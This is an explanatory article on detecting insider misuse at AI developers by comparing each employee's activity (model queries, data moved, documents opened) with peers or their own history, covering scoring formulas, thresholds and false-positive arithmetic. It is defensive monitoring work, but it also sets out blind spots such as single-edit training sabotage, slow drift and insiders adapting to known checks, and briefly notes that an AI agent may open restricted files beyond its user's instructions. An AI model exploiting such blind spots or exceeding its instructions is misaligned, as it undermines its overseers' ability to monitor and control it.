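# Detecting insider misuse at AI developers by comparing people with their peers

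## What is peer-group comparison, and why would an AI developer use it?

Peer-group comparison is a way to look for misconduct inside an organisation. A security team compares each person's activity with that of colleagues who do similar work, then looks more closely at the people who differ most. Statisticians developed the idea to catch credit card fraud, and companies later applied it to their own staff. AI developers have a particular reason to consider it because their employees can use powerful models before anyone outside the company can.

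An engineer at an AI developer might send 6,000 queries in a week to an unreleased model while each of her teammates sends about 400. She may have a deadline, she may have joined a new project that runs the model over a long list of files, or she may be using the model for something the company forbids. A security analyst can't tell which explanation is true from the count alone.

The engineer is an insider, meaning someone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, who could use that access to do harm. Calling someone an insider is not an accusation, since the term covers everyone with a login. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term more broadly to include people who used to have access or who merely know about an organisation's resources. It also counts unintentional harm as part of the threat.

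Insider misuse is the use of authorised access for a forbidden purpose. At an AI developer, it includes harmful use of a model, theft of secrets or of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and sabotage. An engineer who leaks a file by accident has not committed insider misuse. Whistle-blowers are harder to classify. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research, classifies them as malicious but takes no side on the ethics. In an access log, someone collecting documents to report a danger may look much like someone collecting them to sell.

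The engineer's peer group is the people whose activity the company compares with hers, in this case her team. The company could also compare her activity with her own past activity, which is called an own-history baseline. If her activity differs enough from the chosen standard, the software raises an outlier flag, an alert that her activity is statistically unusual, whether or not she broke any rule. In their review *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) wrote that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish that anyone committed fraud, and that it should instead produce a suspicion score to help investigators decide where to look.

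### Why colleagues are the standard

Misuse takes activity (queries, downloads, edits), and some of that activity serves no purpose in the person's job. A security team rarely knows what a job requires in a given week, because job descriptions are vague and projects change. Peer-group comparison uses the activity of colleagues in the same job as a running estimate of what the work requires. Suppose an engineer's queries triple before a launch. The launch probably explains the increase if her whole team's queries tripled too, but if only hers did, the security team needs to look for another explanation.

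Comparing people with their own past cannot correct for that kind of shared change, which is large at AI developers. Transformer's mid-2026 news article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of computing power used to write internal AI code. Much of the staff at such a company could look abnormal against a baseline from six months earlier, but most would look normal when compared with one another in the same week.

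Comparing people with their own history is useful for a specialist who has no real counterpart in the company. She may always differ from her colleagues, and only her own record will show that this is normal for her. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles* (2026), a study of health-care billing, treats a provider's distance from peers and change over time separately for a related reason. When peers are poorly defined, differences in specialisation, case mix or geography can look like deviation. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it grouped a biosecurity tester with ordinary software engineers and then flagged her for asking about viruses.

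Both kinds of standard were in use in fraud research by 2001, when the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand proposed peer group analysis for credit card accounts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010), their procedure used thirteen weeks of data to find the accounts most similar to a target account. It then tracked the target and its peers over four weeks and scored the gap between them with a t-statistic, the target's distance from the centre of the group adjusted for the group's spread. Bolton and Hand also suggested break point analysis, which uses an own-history baseline to look for changes within a single account.

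Peers in that design were accounts that had behaved alike, whoever owned them. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017) explain that this approach assumes accounts that behaved alike in the past will continue to do so. They do not expect this to hold for every account. Their version measures the quality of each peer group so that a bank can apply the method where it is most likely to work. It also has to deal with peer groups that contain fraud.

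Corporate security added another way to choose peers. MITRE's *Job Function Access Pattern Analysis*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, describes grouping people by job title, department or place in the hierarchy and flagging those whose access differs from their group's profile. The research firm Gartner named this category of products "user behaviour analytics" in 2014, according to Warner's *User Behavior Analytics (UBA/UEBA)* (2019). A year later, Gartner added "entity" to the name to cover servers and other machines as well as people. According to IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics*, the baselines in such products can include login hours, locations, data transfer volumes, the applications a person opens and the habits of the peer group.

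In *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, Gartner analysts Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018) judged user profiling still insufficiently proven for privileged users, developers and knowledgeable insiders, and noted that such people's work can be highly irregular. They were assessing the products of 2018, but the difficulty comes from the work rather than the software, and most of an AI developer's technical staff belong to these groups.

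### What is different about an AI developer

An insider at an AI developer can abuse the company's models, as well as the money, data and machines that insiders can abuse at most companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that develops it, and notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Later periods of internal use before release have probably been shorter, though outsiders often do not know their length. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During such a period,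 staff have a capability that the public lacks and that outside defenders may not have prepared for.

Some staff also have access to a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers keep such versions so that evaluators can learn how dangerous a model could be when it does not refuse. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure how much the model helped people with virology protocols. A log full of virology questions is normal for those evaluators but would be alarming for an engineer who builds billing software. Peer comparison is an attempt to detect that difference automatically.

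An AI developer also stores valuable models and research. Delaney and colleagues observe that internal models increase insider risk because they are powerful tools for a malicious employee and are themselves worth stealing. Someone who copies the weights takes the model out of the developer's control and can then train away its safety measures. Research secrets, such as an unpublished training method, are also worth money to competitors.

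The logs also differ. A conventional access log shows that a clerk opened a customer's file, but not why. A log of model queries can contain the request itself, in the employee's own words, which often explains much of what she was doing. Developers may not keep or analyse all of this material, however. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators whether they log all interactions with internal models and whether they apply anomaly detection to the logs, but this recommendation is not evidence that any company does either.

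### Three harms and the traces they leave

Harmful use, theft and sabotage leave different traces, and a comparison that works for one may miss another.

Harmful use of a model means using it for something like a cyberattack or the development of a biological weapon. The evidence would be mainly in the logs of prompts and responses, with some in the records of who requested a helpful-only version and why. The number of queries is a poor guide, because a dozen could do serious harm, while the 6,000 that made the engineer stand out could come from a script that sorts error messages. For this harm, it is more useful to compare the subjects she asked about with those that people in her role ask about.

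Theft involves opening files and moving data, so the relevant records come from storage systems, networks and staff laptops. Sadowski and colleagues found that products built to detect data theft relied more on network traffic and device data than other products did. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so it makes sense to compare how much data colleagues move. But a training secret might fit on one page, so when someone opens that document, it is more useful to check whether anyone else in the same job had reason to open it.

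Sabotage is the hardest of the three to detect by comparing people with their peers. The insider threats that Stix and colleagues describe include an employee who tampers with the training of the next model, for instance by subtly changing its data or the measures used to evaluate it. The traces would be in code repositories, the edit histories of datasets and the settings of training runs. But researchers routinely change all of these as part of their work, so a harmful edit adds only one to a count already in the hundreds. A reviewer who reads the edit is more likely to notice it than software that counts edits.

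All these logs record what accounts do, which may not be what their owners intend. An outsider with a stolen password, or an AI agent that an employee started and forgot about, can produce the same flag as a dishonest employee.

### The example company

The example company used from here on is a fictional developer where 2,000 people can use an unreleased model and 2 of them misuse it in a given month. The figure of 2 is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, not an estimate for a real firm. The base rate, the share of monitored people who are misusing their access, is therefore 2 in 2,000, or 0.1%.

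Suppose the company compares everyone with their peers at the end of the month and flags 21 people, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing access | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Innocent | 20 | 1,978 | 1,998 |
| Total | 21 | 1,979 | 2,000 |

The detection rate is the share of misusers whom the system flags, here 1 of 2, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags, here 20 of 1,998, or about 1%. If a system scores person-days (one person's activity on one day), the false-positive rate is the share of innocent person-days it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are misusing their access, here 1 of 21, or a little under 5%.

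People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision, which is dangerous for whoever gets flagged. A manager who hears that the system wrongly flags only 1% of innocent staff may conclude that a flagged engineer is 99% likely to be guilty, but in the table she is about 95% likely to be innocent. This happens even when the system works correctly, because innocent people outnumber misusers by 999 to 1, so even a small fraction of them far outnumbers the single correct flag. Bayes' rule expresses this relation in general form.

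### What the method takes for granted

Peer comparison is only worth running if misuse looks unusual, and it may not. Sadowski and colleagues warned that a user or a whole peer group can be bad from the start of profiling, which makes the bad behaviour part of the standard. Bolton and Hand wrote that money launderers change their habits to suit current detection methods, and that one could pessimistically conclude that only the incompetent ones get caught. An insider at an AI developer could adapt in the same way, since she knows how her colleagues work and may know roughly what the company monitors. The assumption that misuse looks unusual is strongest when the harm requires moving a lot of data, such as copying a large file, because staying within the normal range then limits how much she can take, or at least how quickly. Peer comparison offers very little against sabotage that takes a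 single edit.

The method also works only if investigators can check most unusual activity quickly, since most of what it flags will be innocent. In the engineer's case, reading her queries or talking briefly to her manager might be enough. If every check at the example company took half an hour, the month's 21 flags would take about ten and a half hours. At two days each, they would occupy two investigators roughly full time, and a company with only one would exceed its alert budget, the number of flags that investigators can examine properly in a given period. The most important checks may well be the slowest, because deciding whether a biosecurity tester's questions went beyond her assignment takes someone who understands the biology.

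## How is one person's activity compared with a peer group's?

A security team first decides which logged activities to measure and which colleagues to compare each person with. Software then summarises those colleagues' activity, scores the person against the summary on each measure, and combines the results into one score. The team's two decisions matter at least as much as the formulas, because no formula can correct for a badly chosen peer group.

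### Choosing what to measure

In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues computed more than 100 measures of activity for about 5,500 people at an unnamed company, where each person produced roughly 1,000 recorded actions a day. A retired US intelligence officer helped them decide what to look for by listing three things a malicious insider might want to do (destroy, misuse or steal) and five stages of doing it, from exploring the system to escaping notice. The researchers then looked for traces of each in logs of email, files, logins, printing and web use.

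An AI developer would want some of the same measures, but it would also have to measure how people use its models. These seven are plausible candidates:

| Measure | What an unusual value could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Heavy or automated use of a model | Whether any of the queries were harmful |
| Hours of use | Activity while colleagues are asleep, perhaps by someone with a stolen password | Whether the person was travelling or had a deadline |
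| Models and tools reached | Use of a helpful-only model that the job does not require | What someone did with a model she had good reason to use |
| Documents opened | Collection of research secrets from other teams | What the person did with the information afterwards |
| Computing power used | A large training run that nobody approved | Misuse that needs little computation |
| Data moved | Copying of model weights or a large dataset | Theft of a secret that fits on one page |
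| Subject of requests | Questions about viruses or network attacks that colleagues never ask | Whether the questions belonged to an approved test |

Raw counts mostly reflect how busy someone is. Senator and colleagues also computed 28 ratios, such as the share of a person's file activity that involved removable drives. Ratios partly correct for differences in workload. An engineer who opens 300 documents, 3 of them from another team, is probably just busy. One who opens 10 documents, all from another team, has a much lower count but a more unusual pattern.

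Software has to sort requests into categories before it can count them by subject. Weston and colleagues faced a similar problem with card payments, and reduced each account's recent activity to three numbers: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and the entropy of the merchant categories. Entropy measures how evenly spending is spread across the categories, and is zero when it all falls in one. Entropy alone would be a poor measure of model queries, because an engineer who asked only about code last month and only about viruses this month would have an entropy of zero in both months. To notice the change, the company would have to compare the share of her requests in each category.

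Every measure also needs a time period. Weston and colleagues recalculated their three numbers at midnight each day from the previous few days of activity, and found that shorter windows were more sensitive to new transactions. At an AI developer, a one-day window would show a burst of downloads that a monthly total might hide, but it would also make activity around many ordinary deadlines look unusual.

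A count of zero also needs care because it can have several causes. Niall Adams, David Hand and colleagues wrote about fraud at cash machines in Expert Update's *Special Issue on the 2nd UK KDD Workshop* (2006). A zero in their data could mean that nobody wanted cash that day, or that the machine was empty or broken. In the same way, an engineer with no logged queries may be on holiday, or the logging may have failed.

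### Forming the peer group

The simplest peer group is everyone with the same job title or on the same team. Weston and colleagues worked on card accounts but noted that, for employee fraud, people with the same job description form a natural group. The staff directory already lists job titles and teams, and it is easy to explain to a data engineer that her activity differed from that of the other data engineers.

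But directories are often incomplete or out of date. *Who Do I Belong To?* (Lin, 2016) reported that a single directory field, such as department or title, typically covered only 50% to 90% of users. Lin was chief data scientist at Exabeam, which sells monitoring software, so he had a commercial reason to point out the problem. Titles can also be too broad. "Member of technical staff" could describe someone who trains models, someone who tests them for biological risks and someone who maintains the build system, and their queries would have little in common.

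Grouping by position in the reporting line means comparing people who share a manager, or a more senior manager if the team is small. This may match real teams better than grouping by job title does, but one manager's staff can have quite different jobs. A reorganisation can also change an engineer's peers without changing her work. If a manager is directing the misuse, everyone who reports to her may look normal because they are being compared with each other.

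Clustering groups people by what they do, regardless of where they sit in the directory. In k-means, a common procedure that Vic Rayward-Smith describes in Expert Update, software picks several starting points and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the centre of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The result depends heavily on units. If one measure is megabytes moved and another is the number of models used, the megabytes will almost entirely determine the groups unless the company rescales both measures. Rayward-Smith also warns that correlated measures can give one underlying fact too much influence. Queries, hours and computing power could have that effect if all three mostly reflect how much someone uses the model.

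Clustering can find working groups that no directory lists. Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, formed groups from people's patterns of logging in to Windows computers. But clustering can also hide a misuser by grouping them with people who behave the same way. If an engineer starts copying large files every night, the software might group her with the administrators who run backups, for whom this is normal. Her job title would have shown that she didn't belong with them. The company can reduce this risk by clustering on activity from an earlier period, or by leaving out the measure it intends to score.

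A peer group can be made up of people who have recently worked together, so that it changes as their work changes. Senator and colleagues built such groups by using software to map who emailed whom and who shared files or printers, then finding sets of people with many links between them. An AI developer could also use code reviews and shared documents. But collaborators do not always do similar work. A lawyer who advises a training team, for example, would normally open different files from its engineers. A more serious problem is that insiders who plan misuse together could be placed in the same group. In the main scenario that Senator and colleagues tested, three insiders used instant messages and email to plan a theft of intellectual property and start a company. If people were grouped by their messages, those three could end up being compared with one another.

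Most people belong to several groups, and an action can look normal in one but unusual in another. In Lin's example, an action is normal for the user's department and job title but abnormal for people at the same location. If the company flags anything that looks unusual in any group, people who belong to more groups get more scrutiny. If it flags only activity that looks unusual in every group, a single group in which almost anything looks normal can keep its members' activity from being flagged.

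Lin's solution is to weight each group by how closely the person's past activity resembles that of its members. Suppose an engineer scores 4 against her official team and 1 against a testing project where she now does most of her work. With weights of 25% and 75%, her combined score is 1.75. However, this method has the same weakness as clustering, because it gives the most weight to the group she already behaves like.

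### Scoring one measure

To summarise a group, software needs a centre and a typical distance from it. The ordinary z-score uses the mean and the standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here x is the person's own value, so a z-score of 2 puts her two standard deviations above the group's average. An extreme value distorts this calculation because it pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. The robust version uses medians instead:

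robust z = (x − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation. To find it, the software measures how far each person is above or below the group's median and takes the median of those distances. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve.

Consider the engineer who sent 6,000 queries in a week. Suppose that her eleven teammates sent 310, 340, 360, 380, 390, 400, 410, 420, 440, 460 and 490, an average of 400. With all twelve people in the group, the two methods give these results:

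| | Mean-based | Median-based |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the group | 867 | 405 |
| Spread of the group | 1,617 | 59 |
| Score of the engineer (6,000 queries) | 3.2 | 94 |
| Score of the next-heaviest user (490 queries) | −0.2 | 1.4 |

The spread is the standard deviation for the mean-based score and 1.4826 × MAD for the median-based score. The engineer's own queries account for nearly all of the standard deviation, which makes her look much less unusual than she is. In a team this small, even 60,000 queries would barely have raised her mean-based score. The colleague with 490 queries, the team's second-heaviest user, falls below the mean. The median-based score avoids both problems. A score of 94 does not make the engineer thirty times as suspicious as a score of 3.2 would, since both scores are based on the same 6,000 queries. Where to set the cut-off for a flag is a separate decision.

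One extreme person can also hide another, which statisticians call masking. If the colleague with 490 queries had sent 1,200, about three times the team's usual number, her mean-based score would be only 0.2, while her median-based score would be 13. Weston and colleagues dealt with masking in card data by excluding accounts that had moved far from their own peers that day, keeping the 75% of each group's members that were closest to their own peer groups.

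The median-based score fails for rare actions. If more than half of a team never opens a helpful-only model, the median and the MAD are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. For such actions, it is simpler to check whether any peer has done the same. Lin describes raising a user's risk score when the user opens something for the first time and nobody in their department is known to have opened it.

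Percentile rank uses only the order of the values:

percentile rank = 100 × (number of peers with lower values ÷ number of peers)

The engineer's rank is 100, but it would also be 100 if she had sent 491 queries. Someone usually comes first in every team every week, so a high rank alone is weak evidence. Ranks are useful when a company wants to put very different measures on the same scale without letting one huge value dominate.

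### Scoring several measures together

A person can be ordinary on every measure and still have an unusual combination of them. Mahalanobis distance detects this by taking account of how the measures normally vary together. The formula that Weston and colleagues used is:

D = √[(y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)]

In this formula, y is the list of the person's values and μ is the list of the group's averages. C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measure varies and how each pair varies together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, is the matrix equivalent of dividing by the spread. With only one measure, D is the z-score without its sign.

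Suppose that the number of documents engineers open and the number of code changes they submit have a correlation of 0.9. An engineer who is two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 from the group average. An engineer who is two standard deviations above average on documents but two below on code changes has a distance of about 8.9, because she reads far more than her output would suggest. She may be collecting documents, or she may have joined the company last week and still be learning.

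The method requires many more people than measures. With a team of twelve and twenty measures, the calculation can't be done because the covariance matrix has no inverse. Weston and colleagues used three measures.

Isolation forests find unusual people by counting how many random cuts it takes to separate them from everyone else. The software picks a measure at random and splits the group at a random value within the group's range on that measure. It keeps splitting until each person is alone or it reaches a set limit, then repeats the process many times. Unusual people end up alone after fewer cuts. In the team of twelve, a first cut on the number of queries would isolate the engineer about 97% of the time, because almost all of the range lies between 490 and 6,000.

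This method can handle many measures and doesn't require data that follow a bell curve. Its score is harder to explain, though, because it comes from a very large number of random splits. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) trained a separate forest for each role, so an administrator's activity counted as unusual only if it differed from that of other administrators.

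### Colleagues or the person's own past

Most of these formulas also work with an own-history baseline. Kausar and colleagues used a moving average that changes a little at each step:

new average = 0.08 × latest value + 0.92 × previous average

After about eight steps, half of the average comes from newer activity. The system then measures how far the person's current activity is from that average.

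An own-history baseline is better for catching a sudden change that stays within the group's normal range. If an engineer normally sends 50 queries a week and starts sending 400, on a team that averages 400, her activity is eight times her usual level but average for the team. A peer baseline is better for catching someone whose activity has always been unusual. If an engineer has copied large amounts of data every week since she was hired, her activity looks normal against her own history, and only the comparison with colleagues shows a difference.

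Slow changes are also hard to detect with an own-history baseline, because the average moves with the person's activity. Bolton and Hand mention a suggestion from research on telephone fraud to leave out very suspicious activity when updating the baseline. That excludes a large spike, but it does little about a series of small increases that never look suspicious individually.

Senator and colleagues compared several baselines on real computer records to which a separate team had added simulated misuse. Ranking each person's day against that person's other days gave the best results. In the September data, which contained 98 person-days of misuse, this method put 72 of them among its 5,000 most suspicious person-days. The same algorithm found 57 when it ranked people against the whole workforce on the same day.

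The order reversed near the top of the list, where the own-history method found 3 days of misuse among the 500 most suspicious person-days and the workforce comparison found 20. Investigators who could check only a few hundred cases would have done better with the workforce comparison. The test may also have favoured own-history baselines, because the team added misuse to the records of real employees whose earlier activity was presumably innocent. An own-history baseline would have been less able to catch an insider who had misused her access from the start.

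Peer comparison did better in the cash machine study in Expert Update. The researchers had daily withdrawals from 700 machines and altered the records of 74 to imitate theft by staff. For each machine, their peer method found the 20 others with the most similar withdrawals over the previous seven days, then compared that day's withdrawals with theirs. It identified 54% of the altered machines, and 27% of its alarms were correct. The best method based on a machine's own history identified 40%, and 22% of its alarms were correct, but it raised alarms sooner. Another own-history method raised no false alarms but found at most 29% of the altered machines. Cash machines have regular weekly and monthly patterns, so these figures are not a forecast of how well the methods would work on research staff.

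AUROC, a common measure of detectors, can hide this difference. It is the chance that a day of misuse gets a higher score than a normal day. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that 99.5% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC paired days from different people. The study's language model scored both a user's profile and her behaviour. When it scored only the behaviour, the chance that an insider's day of misuse outscored one of her own normal days rose from 68% to 85%. This better ranking of each person's days helps an analyst reviewing one person, but it does not show that the system would catch more insiders at a given cut-off.

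### Following someone away from former peers

Bolton and Hand's peer group analysis, which picks peers by their past similarity, can also reveal a gradual drift. Suppose an engineer and ten colleagues each moved about 5 gigabytes of data a week during the spring. In the first three weeks of summer, the colleagues average 6 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 1.5, while she moves 7, 10 and then 15. Her z-scores against them are 0.7, 2.7 and 6. If a new project had raised everyone's total to 15, her score would have stayed near zero. The drift is visible because the software chose her peers before her activity changed. If it had chosen new peers each week from her latest activity, it might have matched her with people who always move 15 gigabytes, which would have hidden the drift.

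Weston and colleagues measured the quality of a peer group by rescaling the data so that different periods were comparable, then averaging the squared distance between an account and its peers over time. A small average means a good peer group. They also noted that accounts with few transactions are unlikely to follow the same pattern as an account with many, so a heavy user needs other heavy users as peers. Even a good group goes out of date. If an engineer changes teams, her activity will diverge from that of her former peers for an innocent reason, and the company will have to choose new peers for her.

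*Clustering for detection of anomalous behavior and insider threat*, an IBM patent (Chari, Edwards and colleagues, 2019), describes a system that forms new clusters in every time interval and compares each user's current position with her earlier ones. One measure in the patent is Jaccard distance, the share of all the members of two sets who belong to only one of them. If an engineer had ten peers last month and has ten this month, with five people in both groups, then ten of the fifteen people are in only one group, and the distance is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. The system can suppress an alert if her whole group received a new assignment. This design can catch someone who moves into a cluster where her new behaviour looks normal, but the patent only describes the method and is not evidence that it works.

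### Combining the scores

A company that measures seven things in two ways has up to fourteen scores for each person. If it uses only the highest score, every extra measure gives an innocent person another chance to look extreme. Averaging the scores would make one important score hard to notice among thirteen ordinary ones.

Kausar and colleagues used a weighted sum of five scores: the person's departure from her own moving average, the result of the isolation forest, an estimate of her intentions, an analysis of her emails, and a comparison of her data exports with those of people in similar roles. The isolation forest and the peer comparison could only adjust borderline cases. The system capped the z-score for departure from the person's own average at 6 so that a single spike could not dominate the total. It confirmed an alert only if the total was high and there were at least two kinds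 of evidence. The weights were fixed in advance. An AI developer would have trouble checking whether its own weights were right, because it would have few confirmed cases of misuse to learn from.

Scoring someone against both her peers and her own past helps an investigator decide what to check. Someone who is unusual by both standards may have changed in a way that her colleagues have not. Someone who has changed but still resembles her peers may have taken on the team's normal work. Someone who differs from her peers but not from her own past could be a specialist, or could have been misusing her access for a long time, and the investigator would need to know what her job requires to tell which.

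New employees have too little history for a reliable baseline of their own. Hierarchical Bayesian models, the approach that Hawryluk and colleagues drew on, can borrow information from the group. A simple version calculates the expected activity as follows:

expected value = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of weeks of history, and k sets how much history the company wants before it relies mainly on the person's own record. Suppose k is 8, the group averages 400 queries a week, and a new engineer averages 1,000. After two weeks, w is 0.2 and her expected count is 520 queries a week. After 32 weeks, w is 0.8 and her expected count is 880. By then her own habits largely determine what counts as normal for her, which is reasonable for a specialist but risky if she has been misusing the model since she arrived, so it makes sense to also keep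 a separate peer score.

### When agents act under a person's account

All these methods assume that an employee did whatever is logged under her name. That assumption is much weaker when employees use AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent running under an employee's credentials can query models, open documents and move data. If the log records only the account, these actions look like her own.

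Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. The total does not show how many ran under each employee's account, but the same number at the example company, which has 2,000 people, would average 15 agents per person. If an engineer and each of her 15 agents produced 1,000 actions a day, about as many as an employee in the data that Senator and colleagues used, her account would show 16,000 actions a day, of which only 1,000 would be her own.

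Several measures become much less informative when people use AI agents. The number of queries mostly reflects how many agents someone started, and hours of use can include a whole night when that person was asleep. An agent might open hundreds of documents to answer one ordinary question. The first person on a team to use agents heavily will look unusual compared with both her colleagues and her own past, even if everyone else does the same a month later.

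It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible. An agent may open a restricted file because the employee told it to, or because it went beyond her instructions.

A company could give each agent its own identity and record who started it, for what task and with what instructions. Agents can start other agents, so the record has to connect each one to the person who started the first. The company could then compare the employee's instructions with her colleagues', and the agent's actions with those of other agents doing similar tasks. If the agent opened files unrelated to its task, investigators should talk to the employee if her instructions asked for those files. If her instructions were ordinary, they should probably look at the agent first. Leaving agent activity out of the scores would be simpler, but then nobody would check 15,000 of the 16,000 actions in the example above.

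## How far from the group must someone be before they are flagged?

The example company now has a score for each of its 2,000 people and has to decide how high a score must be before an investigator looks at someone. Lowering the cut-off catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. A common choice is three standard deviations above the mean, which works well for data that follow a bell curve, but model usage probably doesn't follow one.

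### What three standard deviations promises

The rule flags anyone whose z-score is above 3. It is attractive because its error rate is known for a normal distribution (the textbook bell curve), in which 0.135% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. The rule ignores the 0.135% that lie equally far below the mean, because a security team has little reason to worry about people who hardly use the model. If activity at the example company followed this curve, the rule would flag about 2.7 of its 2,000 people on each day tested even if nobody was misusing anything, and one investigator could probably check them all.

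A threshold's error rate depends on the shape of the distribution of the data. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) lists the mean, the standard deviation and the MAD among the usual ways to set a threshold, and warns that outliers and the shape of the data can distort the result.

### Why usage breaks the promise

A lognormal distribution is a better first guess than a normal curve for the number of queries each person sends. A normal curve suits a quantity like height, where nobody is ten times the average, but an engineer who writes a script or starts a few agents can easily send ten times as many queries as a colleague. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of each person's count follows a normal curve, while the counts cluster at the low end and have a long tail at the high end.

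Suppose weekly queries at the example company are lognormal, with a median of 400 and a log standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of staff then send between 150 and 1,090 queries. The mean is 400 × √e, or about 659, and the standard deviation is 659 × √(e − 1), or about 864. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean is therefore about 3,250 queries. On the log scale, that is only 2.1 standard deviations above the centre, and about 1.8% of people exceed it. The company gets about 36 flags instead of the 2.7 it expected, although nobody in this example has done anything wrong.

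Real usage may be spread even more widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of coding-agent inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If spending were lognormal, those figures would imply a log standard deviation of about 1.9. The heaviest users would then inflate the standard deviation enough to put the line for flagging near $70,000 a day. Only about 0.6% of people, or 12 in 2,000, would exceed it, but a researcher could spend a hundred times the median without being flagged.

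Harmless usage can be extreme. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, ran up that bill in 30 days. His team of three was running about 100 coding agents on an open-source project, and OpenAI covered the cost. Steinberger said that turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut the bill to about $300,000, so one setting can change a person's measured spending about fourfold. His account averaged about $43,500 a day, which would have been under the $70,000 line.

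Employers may also encourage the behaviour that the rule flags. The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening* reports that staff at OpenAI and Meta compete on internal leaderboards of token use (a token is roughly a word or part of one). One OpenAI engineer processed 210 billion tokens in a week. A rule based on volume alone would flag the people at the top of these leaderboards.

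### A guarantee that holds for any shape

Chebyshev's inequality limits how many values can lie far from the mean, whatever the distribution, provided it has a standard deviation:

share of values at least k standard deviations from the mean ≤ 1 ÷ k²

For k = 3, the limit is one ninth, or 222 people at the example company. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version that covers only high values, gives a limit of 1 ÷ (1 + k²), which is 10%, or 200 people. Both limits are so far above 2.7 that they are of little use to a team that hoped for that many flags.

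The limit is so weak because it has to cover the worst case. If 200 people each send 10,000 queries and the other 1,800 send none, the mean is 1,000, the standard deviation is 3,000, and all 200 heavy users are exactly on the line. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.135% without knowing the shape of the distribution, the company would have to set its line about 27 standard deviations above the mean. In the lognormal example, that is about 24,000 queries a week, sixty times the median.

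### Fitting the line to the data

A log transform is the simplest repair. The company takes the logarithm of every count and applies the three-standard-deviation rule to the results. If the counts really are lognormal, the rule flags 0.135% again. The table compares four ways to draw the line in the lognormal example:

| Rule | Line, in queries a week | Innocent people above it, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
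| Three standard deviations on raw counts | 3,250 | 36 |
| Highest 1% | 4,100 | 20 |
| Three standard deviations on logarithms | 8,000 | 2.7 |
| Cantelli's guarantee of 0.135% | 24,000 | 0.04 |

Using logarithms lowers the false-positive rate but can also miss outliers. The engineer who sent 6,000 queries in a week is above the threshold for raw counts but below the one for logarithms, even though she was far outside her own team's range. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts often add 1 to every count first. That works for queries but can distort measures on which most people score zero, such as use of a helpful-only model.

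An empirical percentile requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The company sorts past person-days and sets the line so that the chosen share lies above it. But one day's data from 2,000 people contain only two or three values in the top 0.135%, so one person working to a deadline could move the line a long way. Sixty days would supply 120,000 person-days and about 162 values above the line, but many of those would come from the same few heavy users, making them less informative than values from 162 different people.

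Extreme-value fits use the moderately high values to estimate how quickly the tail thins out. The company picks a high starting point u, notes the share s of values above it, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed u. The line for a target rate p is then:

line = u + (β ÷ ξ) × [(s ÷ p)^ξ − 1]

β is the scale of the excesses and ξ measures how heavy the tail is. Suppose 5% of people send more than 2,000 queries, β is 1,000 and ξ is 0.3. For a target of 0.135%, the line is about 8,500 queries. If ξ were 0.5, the line would be about 12,200. A few dozen extreme weeks may not be enough to tell whether ξ is 0.3 or 0.5, so the company should treat the line as a rough estimate.

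### Testing many things at once

The 0.135% applies to a single test. If the company checks ten independent measures each day, the chance that an innocent person exceeds at least one line is:

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

That is about 27 people a day. If each day were also independent of the last, about 470 of the 2,000 would receive at least one flag in a month of 20 working days. The real number would be lower because the measures overlap and some people would be flagged repeatedly. For example, someone who runs agents all night will probably score high on queries, hours and computing power together, and may do so every night.

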